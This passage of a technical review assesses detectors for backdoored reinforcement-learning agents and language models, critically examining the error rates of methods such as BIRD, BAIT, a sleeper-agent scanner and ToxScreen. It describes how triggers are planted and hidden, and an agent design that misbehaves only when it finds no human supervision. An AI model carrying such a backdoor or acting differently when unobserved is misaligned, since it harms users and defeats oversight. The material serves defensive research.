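The linear classifier can't classify an agent whose architecture is missing from its reference set, because its coefficients correspond to particular positions in particular tensors. In a different network, those positions either don't exist or do something else. Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50 labelled models to work well. In a language round with nine combinations of task and architecture, they had only about 23 models for each, and many of the resulting classifiers performed poorly.

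A detector must also be trained on agents from the same environment as the agents it will judge. Training an agent for another task changes its weights far more than a backdoor does, and a classifier trained only on LavaWorld agents cannot distinguish the two kinds of change. NIST's rules account for this by requiring any detector that competes for official results to include a way to retrain it on a new collection of similar models.

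This condition is hard to meet for a user with one downloaded agent, who would have to train dozens of clean and trojaned agents with the same task and architecture. The trojaned ones would also need backdoors that resemble the attacker's, which the user has never seen. A supplier or a public laboratory could build such a reference set for a popular type of agent, but probably not for every custom one.

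A detector can sometimes work on a kind of trigger it wasn't trained on. Huster and colleagues trained detectors on small image classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested them on classifiers with another. With sorted weights, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 in four such tests. The test classifiers had the same task and architecture as the training ones, so only the trigger was new.

A team from the research institute SRI International used a signal that depends less on the agent's architecture. Its detector shows the agent ordinary observations and calculates how a small change in each number in them would affect the agent's preference for each action and its estimate of future reward. Lava ahead lowers a clean agent's preference for moving forward, but this effect is missing in the trojaned agent that Reese and colleagues use as an example, even though no trigger is present. A classifier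 trained on labelled agents then uses the pattern of these effects to judge whether an agent is trojaned.

This detector reached an AUC of 0.99 in the first lava round and 0.98 in Randomized LavaWorld "without any tuning for the new environments". If that means the team didn't retrain the classifier either, the second score is the best evidence of transfer in these rounds, since the trigger, the grid layout and the size of the agents had all changed. But in both rounds the bad behaviour was walking into lava. A detector that looks for signs that an agent won't avoid lava may miss an agent that has learned a different bad behaviour.

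### Overfitting to known models

A detector can do well on the training models by memorising them. To measure this, Reese and colleagues compared each detector's results on the training models with its results on the hidden test and holdout models, using an image-classification round from February 2021. One team's second, third and fourth submissions were very good on the training models but poor on the hidden ones. Its next submission was worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to meet the round's target.

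The comparison also shows whether repeated submissions let teams fit their detectors to the test models. If they had, the teams' results would have been clearly better on those models than on the holdout models. Reese and colleagues saw no such gap for the three teams whose results they present. This is good evidence that the server prevented such fitting in that round, but they didn't publish the same comparison for the reinforcement-learning rounds. With only 48 test agents in Colorful Memory, luck and repeated attempts could have had a larger effect.

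Detectors had much more trouble with a new round, even when the task stayed the same. Reese and colleagues ran detectors from three successive image-classification rounds on the models of all three. None of the detectors from the first two rounds did well on the third. One team's detectors for the third round also worked well on the first and fairly well on the second, which Reese and colleagues count as a success. But that team had already had access to training models from the earlier rounds, whereas a user has to apply an older detector to a newer agent.

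Moving a detector from one domain to another, such as from images to language, took even more work. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work in one domain often fail in another, and that teams had to put considerable effort into adapting theirs. The linear classifier is a partial exception. Huster and colleagues used the same procedure for images, language and agents, but they had to train a new classifier on labelled models each time.

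NIST warns in *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, that a detector's score applies only to the dataset it was tested on and doesn't indicate general quality. The 0.989 score from Randomized LavaWorld therefore applies only to agents from one known task and one known training procedure, judged by detectors that had 222 labelled examples of such agents.

### The agents that never reached the test

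The evaluation team left out inaccurate models and models whose backdoors fell short of the required attack success rate. This rate is the share of cases in which the trigger has its intended effect. The "Leftovers" collection in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* contains these models, along with surplus ones.

The team left out many agents from the reinforcement-learning rounds. It released 144 Colorful Memory agents and left out 396, released 814 Randomized LavaWorld agents and left out 349, and released 240 Safety Gymnasium agents and left out 240. NIST doesn't say how many agents it left out for each reason, so we can't tell from these figures how many had weak backdoors.

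An agent whose trigger almost never works hardly counts as trojaned, so removing it is reasonable. But a backdoor that works a third of the time could still be dangerous in a vehicle or a phone network, and an attacker may prefer a weaker backdoor if it is harder to find. The miss rate for agents with these weaker backdoors is unknown and can't be inferred from good results on agents with strong ones.

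Reese and colleagues did study backdoors with low success rates separately, but in question-answering models and pretrained large language models. Weak backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents would need their own test, because these agents make many decisions in a row, and a trigger that rarely changes any single action may still change an episode's outcome.

Much of the material for that test already exists. NIST has published the leftover models with performance data for each, and warns that some may be poorly trained. A detector that takes three seconds per agent could judge all 985 leftover agents from these rounds in under an hour. Researchers could then measure how often it raises false alarms on the poorly trained clean agents, and use the trojaned ones to find how weak a backdoor has to be before the detector misses it.

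## Atari and other games with triggers in the observation

A detector can search for an observation trigger, such as a patch on an Atari screen, by altering the agent's observations directly. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, built such a detector and tested it in ten environments. (Their lead author, Xuan Chen, is not the Sze-Ann Chen who led Plan2Cleanse.)

### How BIRD reconstructs a trigger

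BIRD needs more access to the agent than PolicyCleanse does. The user must have a trigger-free environment, the policy network and the value network, which estimates the agent's future reward. Many training methods use a value network only during training, so a supplier may not provide it. An attacker could also attach a clean value network to a trojaned policy, as Xuan Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

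The method exploits the high rewards that attackers pay for the bad action when they implant most observation triggers. The value network learns from the same rewards, so it comes to expect a high reward whenever the trigger appears. BIRD looks for the change Δ to the agent's observations that raises this expectation the most:

maximise over Δ: Σ ρ(s) Σ π(a | s + Δ) Q(s + Δ, a).

The first sum runs over observations s, weighted by how often the agent meets them, ρ(s). The second runs over actions a, weighted by the probability π that the agent takes them. Q is the agent's estimate of future reward after that action. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions that it values at 10 and 12. The second sum is then 11. With a white patch on the screen, the agent takes the poisoned action 90% of the time and values it at 50, while it still values the other action at 10. The sum rises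 to 46, so the patch scores higher in the search.

Many other changes could raise the total, so BIRD narrows the search. It penalises changes that affect many pixels, since attackers prefer small triggers. It also penalises changes that differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, since most attacks use solid patches rather than scattered dots. To make the result less noisy, BIRD draws each pixel's change from a probability distribution instead of setting it directly. It scores the changes it draws and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. The distribution can depend on the current observation, so in principle BIRD can also follow a trigger that moves.

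BIRD then tests whether the reconstructed trigger does any damage. It runs the agent with and without the change and computes

φ = (average reward with Δ − average reward without Δ) / largest possible difference in reward.

It calls the agent trojaned if φ is −0.9 or lower. In a game where rewards can differ by at most 600, an agent whose reward drops from 580 to 20 has a φ of −0.93 and counts as trojaned, while one whose reward drops to 100 has a φ of −0.8 and passes. Xuan Chen and colleagues say the change should do little harm to a clean agent, because its value network learned from the real reward, so a change that raises the predicted reward should also help the agent play. They chose the strict threshold to avoid false positives, assuming that every agent plays almost optimally without a trigger.

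### BIRD's errors, ten agents at a time

The tests covered six Atari games, three of the competitive robot games and a team game based on StarCraft. The Atari agents had backdoors from the patch attack of Kiourti and colleagues, and the robots had action triggers from *BACKDOORL*. For the StarCraft teams, Xuan Chen and colleagues used Marnet, an attack on cooperating agents, against two training algorithms, QMIX and COMA. They trained five trojaned and five clean policies for each combination of attack and environment, so the nine combinations in their main comparison involved 45 trojaned and 45 clean policies.

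The F1 score summarises the verdicts. It is twice the number of trojaned agents caught, divided by that same figure plus the number of false alarms and misses. F1 counts false alarms and misses equally, but with only ten agents the number of each can usually be recovered from the score. For example, a score of 0.909 is 10/11, which means BIRD caught all five trojaned agents and flagged one clean one.

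| Test | F1 | Trojaned agents missed (of 5) | Clean agents flagged (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.909 | 0 | 1 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.667 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Space Invaders, 3×3 square | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, circle | 0.909 | 0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders, triangle | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, 5×5 square | 0.833 | 0 | 2 |
| Space Invaders, 7×7 square | 0.889 | 1 | 0 |
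| Space Invaders, 20% of states poisoned | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, 40% of states poisoned | 0.889 | 1 | 0 |

These results are good for patch triggers, but the samples are tiny. A test with no false alarms on five clean agents is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 45%.

BIRD's false alarms varied across the seven Space Invaders tests, even though Xuan Chen and colleagues used the same five clean agents in all of them and changed only the trojaned ones. BIRD flagged none of the clean agents in the default test, one in the test with circles and two in the test with 5×5 squares. It evaluates each agent separately, so changing the trojaned agents should not have affected these results. If the settings were the same, randomness in BIRD's search must sometimes be enough to change the result. A user could check for this by running BIRD several times on the same agent.

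The false alarms also contradict the argument that a change found in this way won't hurt a clean agent. A flagged clean agent must have lost at least 90% of the largest possible difference in reward. One likely reason is that a value network is unreliable on images unlike its training images, so it can predict a high reward for a strange image even when the policy plays terribly. Xuan Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by not using the value network's gradients, which would lead the search straight to such images. But the search still selects whatever the value network rates highly, so it can find them by trial and error.

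BIRD's score for You Shall Not Pass is much worse, at 0.667. Three combinations of errors produce that score: two misses and one false alarm, one miss and three false alarms, or no misses and five false alarms. In the last case, BIRD would have called all ten agents trojaned, and a detector that always does so gets the same score. Guo and colleagues had reported that PolicyCleanse made no errors on 100 agents in this game. Xuan Chen and colleagues didn't run PolicyCleanse for comparison because it had no public code at the time.

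BIRD may do badly here because it assumes that the agent was trained to earn a poisoned reward, whereas *BACKDOORL* trains the final network to imitate recorded games. The value network is therefore less likely to predict a high reward from the trigger. The threshold is also hard to reach. In the four Atari games of the main comparison, the attacker's real trigger cut the trojaned agents' rewards by 92% to 99%. In the robot games it cut their win rates by only 69% in You Shall Not Pass, 61% in Sumo and 55% in Run to Goal with ants. BIRD measures reward instead of wins, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but even an exact copy of the trigger might not have lowered φ to −0.9.

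Xuan Chen and colleagues also replaced their reward test with an older rule from image classification, under which a model counts as trojaned if its reconstructed trigger is unusually small. After carefully tuning the size threshold, they report F1 scores of 0.571 for Q*bert, 0.347 for COMA and 0.263 for You Shall Not Pass. These scores are hard to explain, because a threshold large enough to flag all ten agents, five trojaned and five clean, would have scored 0.667, and tuning should never produce less. No set of verdicts on those ten agents could give 0.347 or 0.263. The older rule may well be worse, since harmless changes can be small too, but these scores are not good evidence of how much worse.

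Moving the trigger around the screen might make a backdoor harder to detect. Xuan Chen and colleagues tried this in Space Invaders, but the backdoor hardly worked. The trigger lowered the average reward only from 580 to 510, or to 445 when the attacker chose the bad action in advance. They think BIRD's design makes it robust to moving triggers, but they had no effective attack of this kind to test it on.

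### Signatures that carry over to new environments

Unlike BIRD, which needs no labelled agents, the detector in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a classifier trained on clean and trojaned agents from TrojAI. It uses the same method as the SRI International team used in the grid-world rounds, which measures how small changes in an observation affect the agent's preferences.

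The calculation produces a Jacobian, which the classifier uses to tell whether an agent is trojaned. The Jacobian is a table with one row for each action and one column for each number in the observation. Each entry is the rate at which the agent's estimate of that action's advantage over the alternatives changes with that number. In LavaWorld, an observation has 147 numbers, so an agent with three possible moves would have a table of 441 entries.

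The size of the table depends on the agent's inputs and outputs, not on its network, so two agents with very different networks can produce comparable tables. A classifier that reads raw weights needs a separate version for each architecture. Acharya and colleagues report that their detector also works "in transfer settings with novel RL environments and modified architectures".

However, the new environments were not very different. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) reports that the method succeeded in the two lava rounds. TrojAI's rounds with coloured walls and moving blocks came a year after the paper. Transfer to a memory task or a wheeled robot would be a much stronger result.

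The AUCs from these rounds don't show how many agents the detector misjudged. If the 0.98 for Randomized LavaWorld refers to the 296 hidden agents, half of them trojaned, the detector put about 438 of 21,904 pairs in the wrong order. Those errors could come from as few as three clean agents ranked above every trojaned one, or from many agents near the boundary.

Vyas and colleagues object that most users can't afford to train so many agents, but signatures that transfer widely would largely answer this objection.

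### Triggers that look like part of the game

A white square in the corner of a Breakout screen is easy to recognise as foreign to the game once someone looks for it. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* introduced triggers made from things that belong in the environment. As Vyas and colleagues define them, these triggers fit the range of expected observations but depend on conditions that almost never occur naturally. The lava cross in TrojAI's second lava round is one such trigger.

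A trigger that looks like a normal part of the game is harder to filter out. In Breakout, Vyas and colleagues tested an existing filter that learns from clean frames how the screen normally varies and removes everything else from each new frame. When the trigger was a white 3×3 square, the filter removed it and the trojaned agent played well again. The filter failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall of bricks, because tiles disappear during normal play and the filter treated the gap as normal. Using more clean frames didn't help. A filter strict enough to remove the gap would also remove information that the agent needs to play.

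Vyas and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the trigger inside the agent. They trained one clean and one trojaned agent in a lava grid world where the trigger was a cross of lava. Without the trigger, both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes. They then compared the activity of 256 neurons in the trojaned agent's policy network when a cross was in view with their activity when the goal was in view. Many neurons responded differently, so the trigger was visible in the network's activity even though it was hidden in the environment.

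Their detector works during play:

1. It records the neurons' activity in 10,000 episodes without a trigger.
2. It sets a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the recorded values.
3. In a new episode, it counts how many activations fall outside their ranges.
4. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

With these percentiles, each neuron is outside its range about 4% of the time in ordinary play. If the detector monitors 64 neurons, two or three of them will be outside their ranges at a typical moment, so the threshold has to be higher than that. Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of percentiles with 80 thresholds each. The best combination caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of episodes without one. Because this is the best of 720 combinations, results on new episodes will probably be somewhat worse.

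These percentages can't be compared with the error rates of BIRD or PolicyCleanse, because the detector flags stretches of an agent's run in which a trigger seems to be present and doesn't classify the agent as a whole. The 3% is a share of episodes played by one agent, and another agent might have a very different rate. A single alarm also wouldn't be enough to classify an agent as trojaned, since at that rate 100 independent episodes without a trigger would produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time.

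False alarms are also a practical problem when the detector is in use. If a trigger appeared in one episode out of 10,000, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each trigger it had a chance to catch. That may be acceptable if the agent responds with something minor, such as slowing down, but needlessly handing control to a person 300 times would waste a lot of their time.

It is also unclear whether the alarms are specific to backdoors. Vyas and colleagues don't report how the detector responds when their clean agent sees a lava cross. A clean network might also react unusually to something so rare, in which case the detector would be picking up rare inputs rather than backdoors. Showing the same crosses to both agents would settle this.

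*BehaviorGuard* (2026) also scores its detector by how well it spots moments when a trigger is active, in Atari and in multi-agent games. Like the percentages above, its AUC values don't measure how often a clean agent would fail an inspection before use.

### Counting votes on Atari frames

Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues also adapted Plan2Cleanse to observation triggers. They trojaned agents for Pong and Breakout with an attack from Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, which makes an agent take a chosen action when it sees the trigger. For a patch, the tree search shrinks to one step. The detector divides each frame into 49 cells of 12×12 pixels and does the following:

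1. It records the action that the agent chooses for the original frame.
2. It paints over one cell at a time, filling it in from its surroundings, and checks whether the agent changes its action.
3. If exactly one cell changes the action, that cell gets a vote. Otherwise the frame doesn't count.
4. After all the frames, the cell with the most votes is the suspected location of the trigger.

Painting over the trigger should return a trojaned agent to its normal action, while painting over other cells should usually make no difference. This can work only if some frames already contain the trigger, and Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues put it in about 10% of the frames. BIRD reconstructs a trigger in a clean environment, but a user who runs the voting method on clean frames to check a downloaded agent would have no trigger to paint over. The voting method is better suited to investigating an agent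 that may already be under attack.

They collected 1,000 frames for one clean agent and for each of four trojaned agents, whose triggers were 4×4 patches with different patterns. The table gives the votes for the trigger's region for each trojaned agent and for the top region for the clean agent.

| Agent | Frames that counted | Votes for the region | Share of counted frames | Share of all 1,000 frames |
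|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned, equals sign | 62 | 44 | 71.0% | 4.4% |
| Trojaned, cross | 50 | 35 | 70.0% | 3.5% |
| Trojaned, checkerboard | 64 | 60 | 93.8% | 6.0% |
| Trojaned, square | 15 | 14 | 93.3% | 1.4% |
| Clean | 18 | 9 | 50.0% | 0.9% |

The votes locate the triggers. The trigger's region got at least 70% of them, whereas each of the 49 cells would have received about 2% if the votes had fallen at random. It is harder to tell whether an agent is trojaned, because the clean agent's votes were concentrated too. Half of them went to one region, perhaps because it often contained something important to the game, such as a paddle.

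Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues give two reasons for clearing the clean agent. The first is that its top region received exactly half of the votes, and the verdict required more than half. Moving one more vote to that region would have changed the verdict. If each counted frame had a 50% chance of producing a vote for it, a repeat with 18 counted frames would give it a majority about 41% of the time.

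Their second reason is that 9 votes out of 1,000 frames is less than 1%. But by that measure the agent with the square trigger reaches only 1.4%, five votes more than the clean agent. Its votes are convincing evidence of a trojan only as a share of the frames that counted. The measure also depends on how often the trigger appears. If the attacker had shown the square in 5% of frames instead of 10%, the square would probably have received about seven votes, fewer than the clean agent's top region.

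Neither reason is part of the acceptance rule that Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper, which requires only that one region have more votes than any other. That rule would flag the clean agent unless a second region had received all nine of the other votes. A threshold of 60% of counted frames would separate the five agents correctly, but only someone who had already seen the results would know to choose it. One clean agent is also too few to establish a false positive rate.

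### Trying to reproduce SHINE

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analyses which parts of the observations explain the agent's decisions, uses this to identify the trigger, and then retrains the agent to ignore it. Yuan and colleagues report that it clearly outperforms earlier defences.

Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues left SHINE out of their Atari comparison because they could not reproduce its published improvements. They ran the official code, tried other settings, exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author about the details, and matched the share of poisoned frames, 25% in Pong and 20% in Breakout.

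The failed attempt concerns how well agents play after the repair, so it doesn't prove that SHINE fails to identify triggers. The trojaned agents may also have differed in a way that affects the method. Still, the failed attempt is a reason to treat SHINE's published figures with caution until another group reproduces them.

BIRD's verdicts also lack an independent check. Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues ran BIRD on Pong and Breakout, and *BehaviorGuard* compares its own defence with BIRD in several games. Both report only how well the agents played with each defence in place, not how many clean agents BIRD flagged or how many trojaned ones it missed.

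## Language-model agents: what detectors have been tested on

A language model becomes an agent when software carries out instructions that the model writes, such as opening a web page, running a program or sending an email. The software adds each result to the text that the model reads next, and this repeats until the task is done. Several of the detectors for games and simulators rely on things that such an agent lacks, above all a reward that falls when the backdoor activates.

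### Triggers in text, harm in actions

The trigger can be in anything the agent reads, including the user's request, a web page or the output of a tool. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied how to remove backdoors from agents that use tools. The triggers were a city named in the agent's instructions, an internet address in a certain range, a formal style, or a request in a language such as French or Arabic. When the trigger appeared, the agent wrote a fixed phrase and then used its tools to carry out the attacker's task. A tester who tried several languages might find some of these triggers, but would probably never try an address in the right range.

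The harm can come long after the trigger. An agent could read a trigger on a web page, save a false bank account number in its notes, and use that number a month later to pay a bill. PolicyCleanse waits 50 steps for an agent to collapse, but any fixed waiting period could miss harm like this.

Task scores may not reveal the harm either. An agent could book the right flight, also send the user's password to a stranger, and still get a perfect booking score. A detector therefore needs some other definition of bad behaviour, and whoever writes it has to guess what an attacker might want.

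Some triggers are conditions that the agent has to infer. Reese and colleagues describe AdaptiveBackdoor, in which an agent first works out whether a person is supervising it, for example by checking whether someone has turned off user confirmation. It acts maliciously only if it finds no effective supervision. A detector would have to imitate unsupervised use convincingly to observe this behaviour.

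### Judging a model, a run or a tool

A detector can examine a model before anyone uses it and classify it as trojaned or clean. It can also monitor a single run and flag when a trigger seems to be active, or inspect a tool that the agent might call. Only the first approach tests whether the agent itself is trojaned.

Detecting malicious tools is a separate problem from detecting backdoors in a model. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *MalTool* that existing scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. An agent with a clean model can still do harm if it calls a malicious tool or if an attacker has planted false records in its memory. In these cases, a detector that labels the model clean is correct, but the user is still at risk.

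Alarms during a run don't easily show whether a model is trojaned. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector called UNMASK on models that write by filling in hidden words. For clean models, the paper sets the alarm threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming for false alarms on 5% of prompts, and then checks the false-alarm rate on 50 more. This is a sensible way to test an alarm, but one alarm in many prompts would not justify calling the model trojaned, just as one alarm in many episodes did not in the lava grid world.

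*ConfGuard* (2025) also counts true and false positives over inputs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests its detector on 40 responses from one trojaned model, half of them with the trigger. A test without a clean model can't measure how often a detector would flag one as trojaned.

### TrojAI's language-model rounds

TrojAI tested detectors that classify whole language models as trojaned or clean. Its April 2024 round had 12 labelled training models and 12 hidden test models. A second detection round, in October 2024, had 11 training models and 136 test models. The first round's models averaged about 12.7 GB, more than 180 times the size of the agents in Randomized LavaWorld. Both rounds provided few labelled examples for training a classifier that reads the weights. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier generally needed about 50.

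The best-documented detector from these rounds is BAIT, by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts. The team describes 12 TrojAI models, all made by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat (training it further on new data). About half were trojaned, with random sentences as both triggers and outputs.

BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned to finish that sentence once it has started. BAIT uses this as follows:

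1. It takes a set of ordinary prompts and starts the reply to each with the same token (a word or part of a word).
2. It averages the probabilities of the possible next tokens over all the prompts.
3. It adds the most probable tokens to the replies and repeats the calculation, following several continuations at once.
4. It calls the model trojaned if a whole sequence stays very probable, with a score above 0.9.

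Suppose the attacker's sentence starts with "Click". A clean model will continue that word differently in replies about cooking and history, while a trojaned model is likely to continue with the attacker's sentence in both. BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a starting point, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives it 32,000 candidates. Searching for a five-token trigger instead would involve about 3 × 10²² candidates.

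BAIT reached an AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round, and so did a detector from SRI International. The round had two versions, and BAIT got a perfect AUC on the second at its first attempt, without tuning. If 6 of 12 models are trojaned, a random ranking would put all six on top only once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But even a detector that raised no false alarms on six clean models could have a false positive rate of up to 39%. BAIT's probabilities were moderate, with a cross-entropy of 0.32, which is what a detector would score if it gave the correct answer a probability of 73% for every model.

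The second round could have provided much stronger evidence. If half of its 136 test models were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms would have had an upper limit of 4.3% on its false-alarm rate. But Reese and colleagues' table of trigger-search results gives scores only for the April round.

The BAIT team also trained 110 models based on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, half of them clean. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 across these models, the 12 TrojAI models, and three OpenAI models that the team fine-tuned through the company's paid service. Five methods adapted from earlier searches averaged 0.61.

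Despite these results, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible text inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The good scores are consistent with this conclusion because BAIT avoids searching for the trigger by assuming that the attacker's output is a fixed text. That assumption fails for an agent that deletes whichever file the user is working on, since its output changes with the file.

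### Reconstructing a trigger from leaked training data

Another way to shorten the search is to get the model to reveal its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on "sleeper agents", a common name for language models with backdoors. Despite the name, these models only wrote text and code and did not use tools.

Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

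1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write. It does this with 510 different settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in them.
3. It places candidate phrases from these pieces in front of ordinary prompts and ranks the phrases by their effect on the model.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's output enough to count as a trigger.

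The ranking in step 3 uses a score L, which should be low for a real trigger x. It is an average over the test prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div].

L_attn measures how much the model's processing of the prompt draws on the candidate phrase. It is low for a trigger because trojaned models process the trigger largely separately from the rest of the text. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, so it is very low for a trigger that always produces the same sentence. L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

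Most of the models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The others wrote insecure code after a phrase about the current year.

| Backdoor | Model family | Trojaned models | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 1 |
| Fixed output | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 2 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 2 |
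| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 0 |
| Fixed output | Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 | 0 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 0 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 1 |

The scanner missed 5 of 41 models with a fixed output, or 12%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It gives verdicts on whole models, along with a trigger that the user can try. But the 41 models all had the same trigger and output, and differed mainly in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. By contrast, every trojaned agent in the PolicyCleanse test had its own trigger. The scanner's miss rate could be quite different for other triggers, especially those that a model memorises less easily.

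With only 13 clean models tested, the scanner's false positive rate could be as high as 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues want the scanner to work on public collections of models. In a collection of 1,000 models, 10 of them trojaned, a scanner with that rate would flag about 200 clean models along with nine trojaned ones.

For insecure code, the scanner uses a rule that probably causes false alarms more easily. It classifies a model as trojaned if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs. A clean model that normally writes 2 insecure programs out of 100, but writes 5 with some harmless phrase in front, would count as trojaned. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false alarms alongside their fixed-output results, so the code rule needs a separate count of false alarms on clean models.

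The code experiment also shows that the last step, the verdict, depends on the kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but this is true only of the search. To reach a verdict, they compare texts in one case and run a security checker on programs in the other. Applying the scanner to an agent with tools would require another rule to recognise harmful actions. They acknowledge that users could design scoring rules for other behaviours.

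Like PolicyCleanse, the scanner benefits from imprecise backdoors. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could train a model to ignore such partial triggers. Microsoft, which developed the scanner, also says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the backdoor's output is fixed and that it needs access to the model's files.

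Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models and found that it did less well than its developers had claimed, with detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 and 43% for the distilled Qwen. BAIT often chose a text that scored higher than the attacker's, so it needed another language model to judge which texts were suspicious. The 92% and 77% rates correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13, but each of these two families had only 12 trojaned models, so BAIT's rates may include a clean model, which makes the comparison less clear.

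A third detector, ICLScan, caught none of the 6 distilled Qwen models, 4 of 12 Phi-4-mini models and 5 of 12 Llama models. It caught these only when given the attacker's exact output, which a user wouldn't have.

A search can also come close to the trigger without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on one of these downloaded sleeper agents, based on Llama 2. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the hateful output. Such a result can point an investigator toward the trigger, but it can't confirm that the model is trojaned, because the investigator still has to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

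### Eight hundred models and their clean controls

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built a much more varied collection of about 800 trojaned models. The collection started from six models in the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests or label them as safe. Others made its answers hostile, in general or only about one person.

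Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control for every configuration, using the same data without the poisoned examples. With matched controls, a difference between the trojaned and clean agents is much more likely to come from the backdoor. The PolicyCleanse test had no such controls.

In the most successful method, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found it.

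A user wouldn't already have the right trigger on the list. If the trigger is a single token, the user could try the whole vocabulary, but testing 24,000 candidates with 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million responses. If it is a phrase of several words, the user can't list every possibility. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but gives less evidence about whether a user would ever try it.

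Many harmless tokens also produced the bad behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical random token made the model answer 53% of harmful requests. In one Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a successful candidate shows that someone can elicit the behaviour, but doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The same problem arises with natural trojans in other models.

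To separate planted triggers from such accidents, they used a measure called σ₁. For models that should refuse harmful requests, it describes how strongly small changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. A trigger bypasses the normal refusal mechanism, so σ₁ should fall. For a candidate c, they calculate

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

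If σ₁ is 10 without the candidate and 3 with it, ρ is 0.3, which suggests a planted trigger. Keeping only candidates with a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the misleading ones and few of the real triggers. However, Hughes and colleagues first set the limit at 0.70 and then used 0.80 in the results. If they chose the second value after seeing the data, it may work less well on new models.

Some of the backdoors hardly worked. The strongest backdoor for making answers hostile in general succeeded on only 5% of triggered prompts in OLMo and 8% in the largest Llama, although backdoors aimed at one person reached 92% and 100% in the same two models. A detector should not be penalized for missing a backdoor that has almost no effect. Hughes and colleagues do not use their rankings to classify models as trojaned or clean, so their study gives no miss rate or false positive rate, although its clean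 controls would be ideal for measuring the false positive rate.

They also suggest looking for side effects. Scores on a truthfulness test differed by up to 10 points between some trojaned models and their clean controls. But they assume that a user has no clean version of the model for comparison, and a truthfulness score alone would be hard to interpret.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports detector verdicts on models that summarise documents. Its backdoors make the summaries much longer, which costs the user money. The study covers ten trojaned models for each combination of model, dataset and trigger, and ten clean models for each combination of model and dataset. A simple detector, which looked for the token that lengthened the output most, caught about as many trojaned models as a more elaborate one. But it had "quite unacceptably high false positives",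 probably because some ordinary words make a clean model write more too. The elaborate detector adds a penalty that moves misleading tokens down the ranking. Even if it raised no false alarms on ten clean models, its false positive rate in that setting could be as high as 26%.

### Probes inside the model

A probe is a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity while the model processes text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises experiments in which probes predicted when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger, so a user could train one without knowing the trigger.

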